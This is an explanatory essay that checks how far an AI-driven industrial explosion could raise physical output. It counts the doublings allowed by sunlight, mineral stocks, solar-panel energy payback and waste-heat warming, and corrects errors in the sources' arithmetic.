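# How high an industrial explosion could raise output, and whether energy and materials would stop it

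## The claim, and how to count the doublings left

An industrial explosion is a rapid, sustained acceleration of physical production that would occur once machines could build more machines without human labour. The idea comes from the literature on advanced artificial intelligence. If software could run a production line as well as skilled people do, and robots could do the lifting, fitting and welding, factories could make the parts for more factories and for the mines and power plants that supply them. Output might then double every year or faster, whereas the world economy today takes more than twenty years to double.

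The plateau is the level of physical output at which some limit eventually stops an industrial explosion. If it is ten times present output, the explosion would be a brief spurt, but at a million times it would remake the surface of the planet. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, both at the research organisation Forethought, argued that the plateau is "very high", because almost all sunlight goes unused and the elements that industry needs most are common. Their argument takes up about a paragraph of a long paper about other things, with most of the arithmetic in footnotes.

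### Why workers limit growth now

Factories already contain machines that make machines, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that industry has not yet exploded because human labour has always complemented machines. A machinist gets more done with two lathes than with one, but with twenty would leave most of them idle. If a firm adds equipment without adding people, each new piece raises output by less than the last.

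MacAskill and Moorhouse note that owners of capital receive about a quarter of all earnings. In the standard textbook model of production, that share is also the exponent on capital, so doubling every machine and building while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. That 19% gain is too small to make growth self-sustaining. If machines also did the work of people, doubling them would double the workforce along with the equipment. Output would then double, as long as ore and energy kept up, and industry could use the larger output to build still more machines.

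MacAskill and Moorhouse expect somewhat more than a doubling each time, because a larger population of AI systems would also find better methods. The growth rate would therefore rise as industry grew. They see nothing to stop this loop until natural resources run short. Resources are therefore the next candidate for the limit once labour no longer is, and the height of the plateau depends on them.

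All this rests on the strong assumption that AI and robots can substitute for almost all skilled human labour, in mines and on building sites as well as at desks. Even a few exceptions could matter. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that "weak links" tame a growth explosion. A weak link is a task that improves slowly while the rest of production depends on it, so faster progress elsewhere helps less and less. Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as very preliminary. Their objection concerns whether growth takes off and how quickly, and it would apply even if materials were unlimited.

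Today's robots fall far short of the assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, and named control and cost as the main barriers. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now run 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The stock took a little under seven years to double, with people doing much of the building and installing. The number of humanoid robots is growing faster, from a very small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that about 16,000 were made in 2025, with a doubling time of six months, but they warn against treating that rate as a reliable trend.

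### Three stages, and a guess at the speed

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar, two other Forethought researchers, expect the change to begin with AI systems directing human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that software could watch the job and advise them as they worked. They guess at a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs, which makes about tenfold in all, or 3.3 doublings. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

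The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. These factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so together they can reproduce, even though no single robot copies itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Their size lets them build faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

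Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year at the start of the robot-factory stage. One of their two methods compares factories' output with the value of their capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently a slip), so if all of that value went into new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Roughly half of the value goes to paying human workers, but running factories day and night should more than make up for that. Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less.

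The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, would earn back its price in five months. But doubling the robot population every five months would require building new factories within weeks. Factories take a year or two to build today, and building them faster is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years to account for this, then lower it to about one year because AI would save on the human design and management that now go into a robot's price. They rightly give this method less weight, since the result depends mostly on these adjustments.

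Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. It does read as rough, since the main text settles on "the order of a year" while the appendix ends with "a few years". Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at roughly a year, using a much more detailed model of American industry. That is some support, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the factory method.

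The estimates get much looser after the first doublings. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies show that a complicated thing with a brain can copy itself that fast out of ordinary matter, but they are weaker evidence about how fast steelworks could multiply.

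### The case for a high plateau

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from energy. People use the equivalent of about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This figure counts primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature, before the losses in turning it into electricity or motion. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of it (a terawatt, TW, is a trillion watts). They say that solar collectors over less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would catch enough sunlight to multiply this by 100. The 2% figure needs a separate check against the losses in real panels, but the Earth certainly receives far more energy from sunlight than people use.

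They then consider solar farms in space. If these caught 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work, the energy supply would be more than a billion times today's. The arithmetic is right, since the Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a ten-thousandth of that is 3.8 × 10²² watts, or nearly two billion times today's 20 TW. This shows only that the energy exists, not that industry could capture it. A reader who doubts that industry will ever work at that scale in space can set aside the billionfold estimate and still accept the hundredfold one.

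Energy would be no use without materials, so they also claim that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the Earth's accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon. "Accessible" is ambiguous, and geologists have several measures that differ by huge factors. Reserves are known deposits that miners could extract profitably at today's prices with today's methods. Resources are reserves plus deposits that might become worth mining later, which can include estimates of undiscovered deposits. Crustal abundance is an element's average share of ordinary rock, and multiplying it by the mass of the continental crust gives the total amount there, whatever it would cost to extract.

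MacAskill and Moorhouse use copper as their worked example, in a footnote. They estimate that the solar plants for a hundredfold increase in energy would take 20 billion tonnes of it. Reserves are 0.98 billion tonnes, discovered resources are 2.1 billion, and estimated undiscovered resources are another 3.5 billion. (They add all three to get 6.58 billion, which probably counts the reserves twice; 5.6 billion is the safer sum.) Known and suspected deposits therefore fall short by a factor of three or more, so MacAskill and Moorhouse turn to ordinary rock, since copper makes up about 0.006% of the continental crust. They say that mining 15% of the copper in the crust would be enough, but their own numbers give 0.015%, and an error in converting from kilograms makes the crust ten times too light. Correcting both errors lowers the share to about 0.0015%, which strengthens their case. The calculation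 leaves out the cost of extracting copper from rock too poor to count as ore today. They also expect better technology to use less copper, or to find a substitute.

Historically, it is hard to find any example of people using up all the available reserves of a rare and valuable mineral. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that extraction methods have tended to improve as demand has grown, and that although some minerals have become steadily more expensive, prices overall have not trended upwards. They are right to put this cautiously, because the record comes from a period in which output doubled every few decades. If output doubled every year, miners would have far less time to find new deposits or new methods.

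The passage also leaves out waste heat. It covers only what industry can take in, but used energy leaves as heat, which has to be dissipated. Later in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse do raise the warming that very large energy use would cause, among the hazards of new technology, but they do not lower the plateau to account for it.

### Doublings of what?

According to a footnote, the claim is about physical expansion, in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, rather than economic growth measured in money. The two can differ greatly. American farming employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of the country's GDP, even though farms still produce food. Productivity soared, but people wanted only so much more to eat, so spending moved elsewhere. The same could happen to robots and steel. If factories made a thousand times as much and prices fell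 a thousandfold, the money value of the output would not change. New kinds of goods make growth even harder to measure in money, since it is unclear how GDP should count a product that did not exist the year before.

The doublings left are the number of times output can double before it reaches a given limit. Energy and material limits apply to terawatts and tonnes, so we count in those units. Each limit needs its own count, because an economy could double its energy use without doubling its copper use.

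The number of doublings left is separate from how long they take. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024 whether they take ten years or two hundred. Many familiar objections to explosive growth are about speed. Denain and Rivière, for instance, estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Using part of the output for other purposes also slows growth. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could copy themselves every two years, but only three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles in about two and a half. In both cases, industry reaches the same plateau later.

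### Flows

Sunlight is a flow: a certain amount arrives each second, and using it today takes nothing away from tomorrow. For a flow,

doublings left = log₂(limit ÷ present use)

where log₂ is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach the number in brackets. A hundredfold increase in energy is 6.6 doublings. If people now use 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, then using all of it would be a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. The two-billionfold increase from solar farms in space is about 31. Multiples that sound like different worlds turn into fairly small numbers, and at one doubling a year the hundredfold increase is over in less than seven years.

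The number of doublings left also depends on whether we start from today's robots or today's energy use. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to limit the number of robots. If 5% of sunlight ran humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, the Earth could carry 10¹⁴ of them. That is 30 doublings from the roughly 100,000 humanoids they assume have been built so far. But 5% of sunlight is only about 500 times the world's current energy use, or nine doublings. Both counts are correct, and the first is larger mostly because there are so few humanoid robots today.

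### Stocks

Ore is a stock, and mining it leaves less for later. Here one has to add up everything used along the way. Let *p* be the amount mined per year now and *d* the doubling time in years. After *t* years the yearly rate is *p* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Summing this over *n* doublings, that is from now until year *nd*, gives the total used, and setting the total equal to the stock *S* gives

*S* = *p* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2ⁿ − 1)

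where ln 2 is about 0.693. Solved for the number of doublings, it becomes

*n* = log₂(1 + (*S* × ln 2) / (*p* × *d*)).

Suppose miners extract 1 million tonnes of an imaginary metal a year, and 1 billion tonnes remain in the ground. At the present rate, the metal would last 1,000 years. If mining doubles every year, the formula gives *n* = log₂(1 + 693), or 9.4 doublings, so the metal runs out in 9.4 years. If geologists found another billion tonnes, the metal would last 2,000 years at the present rate, but the discovery would add only one doubling, for a total of 10.4.

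| Stock, in years of present use | Doublings left if use doubles every year | Doublings left if use doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.4 | 16.1 |

Each doubling period uses twice as much as the one before it, and so slightly more than all the earlier ones combined. Doubling the stock therefore adds only one more period. A large discovery adds little, and an estimate of the stock that is wrong by a factor of two hardly matters either. Only errors of a thousandfold or so make a large difference to the argument about the plateau. Errors of that size are possible, because the choice of measure can change the estimate that much. For copper, counting everything in the continental crust instead of only resources raises the stock by a factor of more than 200,000 and adds nearly 18 doublings.

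It also weakens the reassurance that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the supply. If people have used 1% of an element so far and the cumulative total keeps doubling, they reach 100% after 6.6 doublings.

The table also shows that for a stock such as ore, how high output can rise depends somewhat on how fast it grows. With slower growth, output stays at each level for more years and uses up more ore on the way, so the ten-year column is about three doublings lower than the one-year column. Slower growth does not lower the limit set by sunlight.

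Both formulas assume that each unit of output always needs the same amount of energy or metal. If engineers halve the copper in a solar plant, copper allows one more doubling. The stock formula also assumes that a material is gone once used, as oil is when burned, but most of the steel in a bridge can be recovered. Recycling matters most once output has reached its limit. If the economy has mined the last of its ore, it can sustain that output only by recovering metal from what it has already built or learning to do without it. An economy limited by a flow can stay at its limit for as long as the Sun shines.

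## Sunlight on land and sea

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that industry could use a hundred times more energy. That depends first on how much sunlight it could turn into usable power. Above the atmosphere, a surface that squarely faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth blocks about 173,000 TW of this light, as much as a flat disc of the same width would. If all of it were caught without waste, today's energy use could double about 13 times, but real panels fall well short of that.

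### What a square metre of panel delivers

A sphere has four times the surface area of a disc of the same width, so sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, including the night side and the poles. Clouds and air reflect a little over a fifth of this and absorb nearly a quarter, so about 185 watts reach the average square metre of ground or sea. Binder, who modelled the growth of American industry, assumes 200 watts per square metre at a good site, averaged over day and night. The sunniest deserts receive more than 250.

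Binder then assumes panels that turn 25% of this light into electricity. Manufacturers measure efficiency in a laboratory at 25°C under standard light. Outdoors, panels run hotter, collect dust and lose some power in their wiring. Binder multiplies by 0.8 to allow for these losses, which leaves 40 watts.

| Stage | Average watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Facing the Sun, above the atmosphere | 1,361 |
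| Average over the whole globe, day and night | 340 |
| Average at the surface | 185 |
| At a sunny site | 200 |
| Output of a 25% efficient panel there | 50 |
| Output after dust, heat and wiring losses | 40 |

An efficiency of 25% is slightly higher than that of most panels on sale. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*, from a German solar research institute, puts commercial silicon panels at a little over 22%, up from about 16% ten years earlier. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for silicon alone at 28%. A tandem cell can exceed that limit by stacking two materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum. Much of the work on tandem cells uses perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly in layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In the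 laboratory, perovskite on silicon has reached 34.85%, and one perovskite on another 30.1%.

The theoretical maximum efficiency of a two-layer solar cell is about 46%. Raising efficiency from 25% to 46% would less than double the output of a given area, so better panels cannot raise the plateau much.

The 40 watts per square metre is an average over day and night, measured at the panel's output. A factory needs batteries to run at night and power lines if it is far from the panels, and both lose some power. In Binder's design for supplying round-the-clock electricity to a site 1,000 km away, each delivered watt needs about 50% more panel area, which cuts the yield to about 26 watts per square metre. The 40-watt figure suits industry that is next to its panels and runs mostly by day.

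### Testing the 2% figure

MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their figure of less than 2% of the oceans or deserts in the footnote about copper. They multiply 2% of the oceans, or 7.2 million km², by 500 watts per square metre to get 3,600 TW. That is 180 times today's primary energy, so by their own numbers 1.1% of the oceans would be enough. The 500 watts matches no standard measure of sunlight, though they describe it as the most heat the Earth receives. It is well above the 340-watt average at the top of the atmosphere and well below the roughly 1,000 watts that reach the ground at noon under a clear sky. They also leave out the losses in solar panels.

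At 340 watts per square metre, a hundredfold increase (2,000 TW) needs 5.9 million km², or 1.6% of the oceans. The claim therefore holds for the oceans if collectors sit above the clouds and convert all the light that falls on them. At the 40 watts per square metre that real panels yield, the same increase needs 50 million km², which is 14% of the oceans or a third of all land. Real panels on 2% of the oceans would yield about 290 TW, 14 times today's primary energy.

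The claim fails for deserts even with perfect collectors. Deserts cover about a third of all land on the widest definition, which includes polar deserts, so 2% of them is about 1 million km². Getting 2,000 TW from that area would take 2,000 watts per square metre, more than the Sun delivers above Earth's atmosphere. Real panels would have to cover nearly all the world's deserts, including Antarctica, where they would receive far less than 200 watts per square metre.

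This comparison somewhat understates solar power, because a unit of electricity usually does more useful work than a unit of fuel. Engines and power stations waste most of the heat in their fuel, and primary energy includes that heat. A petrol car turns perhaps a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion, whereas an electric car turns most of its battery's energy into motion. A heat pump delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Electricity does less in a few uses, such as making jet fuel from air and water, which takes more electrical energy than the fuel contains.

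If one unit of electricity replaces two units of primary energy on average, which is a rough guess, the hundredfold expansion would need 1,000 TW. That would take 25 million km² of panels, equal to 7% of the oceans or 17% of the land. If one unit replaces three, which seems optimistic for an economy full of smelters and steelworks, the panels would still cover almost 5% of the oceans. The 2% figure for the oceans is therefore too low by a factor of between two and seven. A hundredfold expansion does fit on the planet, but the panels would cover an area between the size of South America and that of Europe and Asia combined.

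### How much land is available

Panels over every square metre of land would yield about 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW). That is 300 times today's primary energy use, or about eight doublings.

| Where the panels go | Area (million km²) | Power at 40 W/m² (TW) | Multiple of today's 20 TW | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sahara | 9 | 360 | 18 | 4.2 |
| All barren land outside the ice sheets | 28 | 1,100 | 56 | 5.8 |
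| Barren land and pasture | 60 | 2,400 | 120 | 6.9 |
| All land | 149 | 6,000 | 300 | 8.2 |
| All oceans | 361 | 14,400 | 720 | 9.5 |
| The whole surface of the Earth | 510 | 20,400 | 1,020 | 10.0 |

The 6 PW figure is a little high because it treats Antarctica and Siberia as sunny sites. Batteries and long power lines would subtract a bit more than half a doubling, and counting electricity as worth twice as much as fuel would add one, so the total stays close to eight doublings.

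Most of this land already has a use. Forests cover about 40 million km² and farms about 48 million, of which some 32 million are pasture. Barren land alone (deserts, bare rock, salt flats and dunes) would support 5.8 doublings. Adding all the pasture brings the total to 6.9, slightly more than the hundredfold increase requires. Covering all the remaining land, including forests and cropland, would add only another 1.3. The last doubling would do by far the most damage, since it would use as much land as all the previous ones combined.

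The need for farmland may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. Food supplies the world's eight billion people with only about 1 TW. Growing it takes so much land because crops store about 1% of the sunlight they receive, and livestock use up most of the energy in their feed. If factories could turn electricity into food at even 10% efficiency, 10 TW would feed everyone, and solar panels over an area the size of the United Kingdom would supply it. Nobody makes food this way on that scale today, but an economy that has reached the fifth or sixth doubling would presumably have the resources to try.

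Wild habitat has no such substitute. MacAskill and Moorhouse list environmental destruction and hard-to-reverse harm to wildlife among the dangers of an industrial explosion. A society that took these dangers seriously would stop well short of eight doublings on land. Solar panels are also darker than sand, so large fields of them would warm the surface.

### Panels at sea, and nuclear power

The oceans have more than twice the area of the land and few owners. But floating panels have to survive waves, salt, algae and barnacles, and they need floats and moorings, which take energy to make. A kilogram of polyethylene float under each square metre would take about 28 megajoules (MJ) to make, which the panel would generate in eight days. That is little energy by today's standards, but several times what it would take to make the lightest panels engineers can plausibly design. Distance is another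 drawback, unless the factories float too. Panels over a large part of the sea would also shade the plankton that carry out roughly half of the world's photosynthesis.

The law on who may build solar farms on the high seas is unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a leading country or company could build vast ones before the law is settled, and would then be hard to dislodge. If they are right, ocean panels might spread faster than careful planning would allow, at least until waves and salt became a problem.

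Nuclear plants take up little space, so fuel is the more likely limit. To supply 2,000 TW of heat, today's reactors would use up roughly 130 million tonnes of uranium a year, because they split less than 1% of mined uranium. Known deposits hold about 8 million tonnes, enough for three weeks. Breeder reactors, which convert the rest of the uranium into fuel, could make those deposits last about ten years. Seawater contains another 4.5 billion tonnes, which could supply breeders for more than 5,000 years if someone found a cheap way to extract it. Fission could therefore support a plateau of this height, but only with breeders and seawater extraction, which no one has used on a large scale.

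Binder sees slow construction as the main drawback of nuclear power. In principle, a nuclear plant could generate as much energy as was used to build it within days or weeks, much as solar panels could. But fission needs large, complicated facilities, and their number cannot double faster than builders can finish new ones. He expects even longer delays for fusion, if it works at all. All the heat from a reactor also adds to what the Sun already supplies, and the planet has to get rid of it.

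### How soon a panel repays its energy

Sunlight affects how fast output could grow as well as how high it could go, because making solar panels takes energy. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 1,200 MJ to make and generates 4 MJ a day, its payback time is 300 days.

If all the electricity from existing panels goes into making more, and each new panel starts contributing at once, the number of panels grows at a continuous rate of 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time. The number then doubles in *T* × ln 2, or about 0.69 *T*. With a payback time of one year, it can double every eight months at best. Doubling once a year at that payback time would require putting 69% of the panels' output into making more panels.

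Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives Fraunhofer's estimates for a typical Chinese-made rooftop panel, from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. For Europe, Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report Delivers Facts about Solar Energy Worldwide* gives 13 to 15 months. Those panels were 19.9% efficient, so current ones probably do somewhat better.

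Binder gets a longer time from his model of American industry, which also counts the energy used by suppliers and their suppliers. If the economy ran on electricity from solar farms, power generation would take 1.6 years to pay for itself, far longer than anything else. Machine tools take 29 days and steel takes 19. The von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, would then be 0.48 a year. The economy would double every 17 months, compared with every seven months with today's mix of energy sources. With solar panels as companies build them now, energy would therefore limit how fast the economy could grow.

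### A thin panel that lasts a year

Panels could generate the energy used to make them much sooner if engineers designed them for that. A silicon panel lasts 25 to 30 years, and most of its weight protects it for that long. Glass alone makes up more than 70% of the mass, according to Sekkat and colleagues. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks or months, a panel that lasts one year will help build many others before it fails. Binder therefore designed a whole power system to last a year and made each part as light as he thought it could be.

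His panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over vegetable beds. Machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground with steel staples. It contains two perovskite layers, each half a micrometre thick. A thin coating of aluminium oxide keeps out moisture, and another of silica prevents scratches. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with around 11 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel.

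At the energy that factories now use per kilogram of each material, a square metre of this film would take 4.1 MJ to make. Nearly half of that goes into the plastic, and very little into the perovskites. At 40 watts, the film generates 4.1 MJ in 28 hours. With copper cables to gather the current and a converter to raise its voltage, the system takes 1.7 days to generate the energy needed to make it, if industry uses the power on site while the Sun is up.

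Solar power has to be stored for use at night. A battery usually takes much more energy to make than it can hold, so Binder looked for a storage material that takes almost no energy to produce, and chose iron ore. Charging an iron-air battery turns iron oxide into metal, and discharging it rusts the metal again. The battery returns only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion needs roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. For transmission, he uses bare aluminium lines on steel towers, as most grids do today.

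For round-the-clock power 1,000 km away, the system takes 0.90 MJ to build per watt delivered, so it returns the energy used to build it in 10.4 days. Cables, converters and power lines account for 64% of that energy, storage for 19% and the panels for 17%. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make as Binder thinks, the time would rise only to 26 days. Distance matters more, since delivering the power 3,000 km away raises the time to 28 days even with the light panels. Better manufacturing could shorten these times. At the thermodynamic minimum for making each material, the 1,000 km system would take 3.4 days, though no real factory would reach that.

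### Factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling about every week. But that figure leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, kilns and cable works, which matters a great deal in a fast-growing economy. A smelter that runs for 30 years spreads its construction energy over 30 years of aluminium. If industry doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made little metal over which to spread that energy.

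Binder handles this with a breakeven time for each type of plant, which is how long the plant must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy used to build it. His aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and produces metal embodying 62 million MJ a year, so it breaks even after 16 days. When industry grows at a rate *g* per day, the average machine has been running for 1/*g* days. At 5% a day that is 20 days, so building the cell adds 16/20, or 80%, to the energy needed to make its aluminium.

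For each manufacturing step, Binder multiplies the payback time by the plant's breakeven time, and adds up the results. Calling this sum *B*, and the payback time without factories *T*, the maximum growth rate satisfies

*g* × (*T* + *g* × *B*) = 1.

For the 1,000 km system with storage, *T* is 10.4 days and *B* is 154 days squared. Solving for *g* gives about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for almost a third of *B*.

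Delays slow growth further, because energy spent today on something that produces no power until next week could have built more panels in the meantime. With robots working continuously and no time lost between steps, most processing takes hours. Refining copper or nickel takes a week, but the system needs little of either. Panels finished at dusk also produce no power until sunrise. Factories cause longer delays. Binder estimates two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, whose linings crack if they warm up too fast. These delays raise the minimum doubling time from 13 to 16 days.

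| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | Doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Slow transport would lengthen these times only slightly. Even if every link in the supply chain delayed materials by twelve days, Binder's four designs could still double in ten days to a month.

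Two or three weeks to build a factory is an extreme assumption, given that Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. But the bound depends little on it. If every plant took a year to build, the same method would still allow a doubling roughly every seven weeks. That would require about 150 plants under construction for every one in operation. There would be enough energy for that, but it is hard to imagine anyone managing it.

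### How far to trust the design

Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it are unproven. Binder assumes that perovskite film could reach 25% efficiency. That looks more plausible now than in his own account, because Sekkat and colleagues report a laboratory record of 30.1% for two stacked perovskites, while he gives 28%. The film's lifetime is a bigger worry. Sekkat and colleagues call it uncertain because the technology is young, and warn that a perovskite layer on silicon might fail years before the silicon does. Binder needs the film to last only one year, but outdoors and behind thin plastic instead of glass. Even a film that failed after two months would not ruin the design, because it would last through nearly four doublings at the maximum rate.

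The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, a small fraction of the nearly 9,000 hours in a year. Binder says simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%. The film also contains caesium and iodine, whose known reserves would run short at around 100 TW unless engineers changed the recipe or found new supplies.

AI models did much of the engineering. Binder developed the design with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He then used its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, to work out the lightest plant for each of 36 manufacturing steps, and had Claude estimate how long each plant would take to build. A model can produce a plausible list of parts for a smelter that would not work, and an engineer might not notice the fault until trying to build it.

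Binder compared his results with real industry. Of the ten plants that matter most, two are heavier than their American counterparts, and most of the others are up to six times lighter. The exception is the truck fleet, which is 19 times lighter, largely because it would run around the clock. When he repeated the calculation with as much equipment as American industry uses today, he got a doubling time of 32 days, not counting delays. These checks make a tenfold error about the factories unlikely, but they do not test the film or the batteries, which he carries over unchanged.

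The bound also accounts only for energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. In his model of today's economy, American industry could double only every five or six months even if energy were free, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would become the limit. If everything else kept up with the 16-day bound, energy supply could grow in about four and a half months from today's 20 TW to the 6 PW that fully covered land would provide.

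If an economy doubled once a year, as Davidson and Hadshar expect the first robot factories to do, and relied on today's solar panels, well over half of its electricity would go into making more panels and the equipment around them. With a payback time of 10 days, the share would fall to 2%. Energy payback would then no longer hold back growth at that speed, even if the design were several times worse than Binder thinks.

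Binder doubts that nanotechnology would speed up energy production much, because very small machines would still have to store power overnight and move it over long distances. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they don't generate or transmit electricity. If nanotechnology could do all its work where the sunlight falls, he thinks energy limits alone might allow a doubling every few days.

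Once growth stops, the film would take less material per square metre to maintain than today's rooftop panels, if it really lasts a year. A glass panel that weighs 11 kilograms per square metre and lasts 25 years uses up 440 grams per square metre a year, while the film uses 100. Even so, the film for 2,000 TW would contain some 3.4 billion tonnes of plastic, about eight times what the world now makes in a year, and all of it would need replacing annually.

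## Waste heat and the temperature of the Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat, which the planet has to radiate to space. An electric car's energy becomes heat in its motor, tyres and brakes and in the air it pushes aside. Light from a lamp warms the walls, and a computer chip turns all its electricity into heat. Some products hold energy for longer. Aluminium stores more than half of the electrical energy used to smelt it, but releases that energy when it corrodes. Over the years, an economy gives off about as much heat as the energy it uses, so doubling its energy use also doubles its heat.

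### How the Earth cools

Space is a vacuum, so the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. Land, sea and air absorb the rest, which is 121,000 TW, or 237 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. An object that radiates this much per square metre has a temperature of about 255 K (−18°C), but the average at ground level is 288 K (15°C). Greenhouse gases such as water vapour and carbon dioxide account for the difference. They let most sunlight through but absorb infrared from the ground, so most of the heat that escapes to space comes from colder air higher up.

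Suppose industry adds heat equal to a fraction *f* of the absorbed sunlight. The Earth then warms until it radiates 1 + *f* times as much as before, which gives a new temperature of

*T*′ = *T* (1 + *f*)^(1/4).

With *T* at 288 K, 1% more heat warms the Earth by about 0.7°C, if greenhouse gases hold back the same share of heat as before.

Humans now use about 20 TW of energy, which releases about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by a hundredth of a degree. A hundredfold increase would raise this to about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about the same amount of heat, according to RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists.

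The formula gives 1.2°C for a hundredfold increase, but it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water. With these included, climate scientists' best estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3°C. A watt of waste heat should warm the planet roughly as much as a watt trapped by greenhouse gases, so a hundredfold expansion powered by reactors would also eventually add about 3°C.

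| Added heat (TW) | Doublings from 20 TW | Watts per square metre | Warming by the formula | Rough warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1°C | 0.3°C |
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 1.2°C | 3°C |
| 6,000 | 8.2 | 12 | 3.5°C | 9°C |
| 20,000 | 10.0 | 39 | 11°C | 30°C or more |
| 86,500 | 12.1 | 170 | 42°C | no stable temperature |

The formula also leaves out an upper limit on how much heat the Earth can radiate. In a very warm, humid atmosphere, water vapour blocks so much infrared that the planet stops radiating more as its surface warms. In climate models, the maximum is around 280 to 300 watts per square metre. If sunlight and industry together supplied more than that, the surface would keep heating until the oceans had boiled away. This leaves room for between 22,000 and 32,000 TW of added heat, or just over ten doublings, though clouds make the exact figure uncertain.

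MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth, the planet's effective temperature (the temperature at which it radiates, now 255 K) would rise by tens of degrees. Half the sunlight is 86,500 TW, for which the formula gives 37°C of effective warming and 42°C at the ground. They offer this as an extreme example, and it is 5.5 doublings beyond their hundredfold increase. But with feedbacks the warming would be much worse than they suggest, since that much power is well past the point at which the oceans boil.

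### Which energy sources add heat

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that was stored in chemical bonds or atomic nuclei, so all their heat adds to what the Earth absorbs from the sun. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, which later becomes heat too, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat. Coal plants add about the same amount and also emit carbon dioxide. Power beamed down from solar collectors in orbit would also add heat, because that sunlight would otherwise miss the planet.

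If energy use kept doubling, waste heat would limit it long before fusion fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in the oceans, could yield 15.8 trillion exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The world now uses 633 exajoules a year. By the formula for stocks, the deuterium is enough for 34 annual doublings of energy use, while heat allows about ten.

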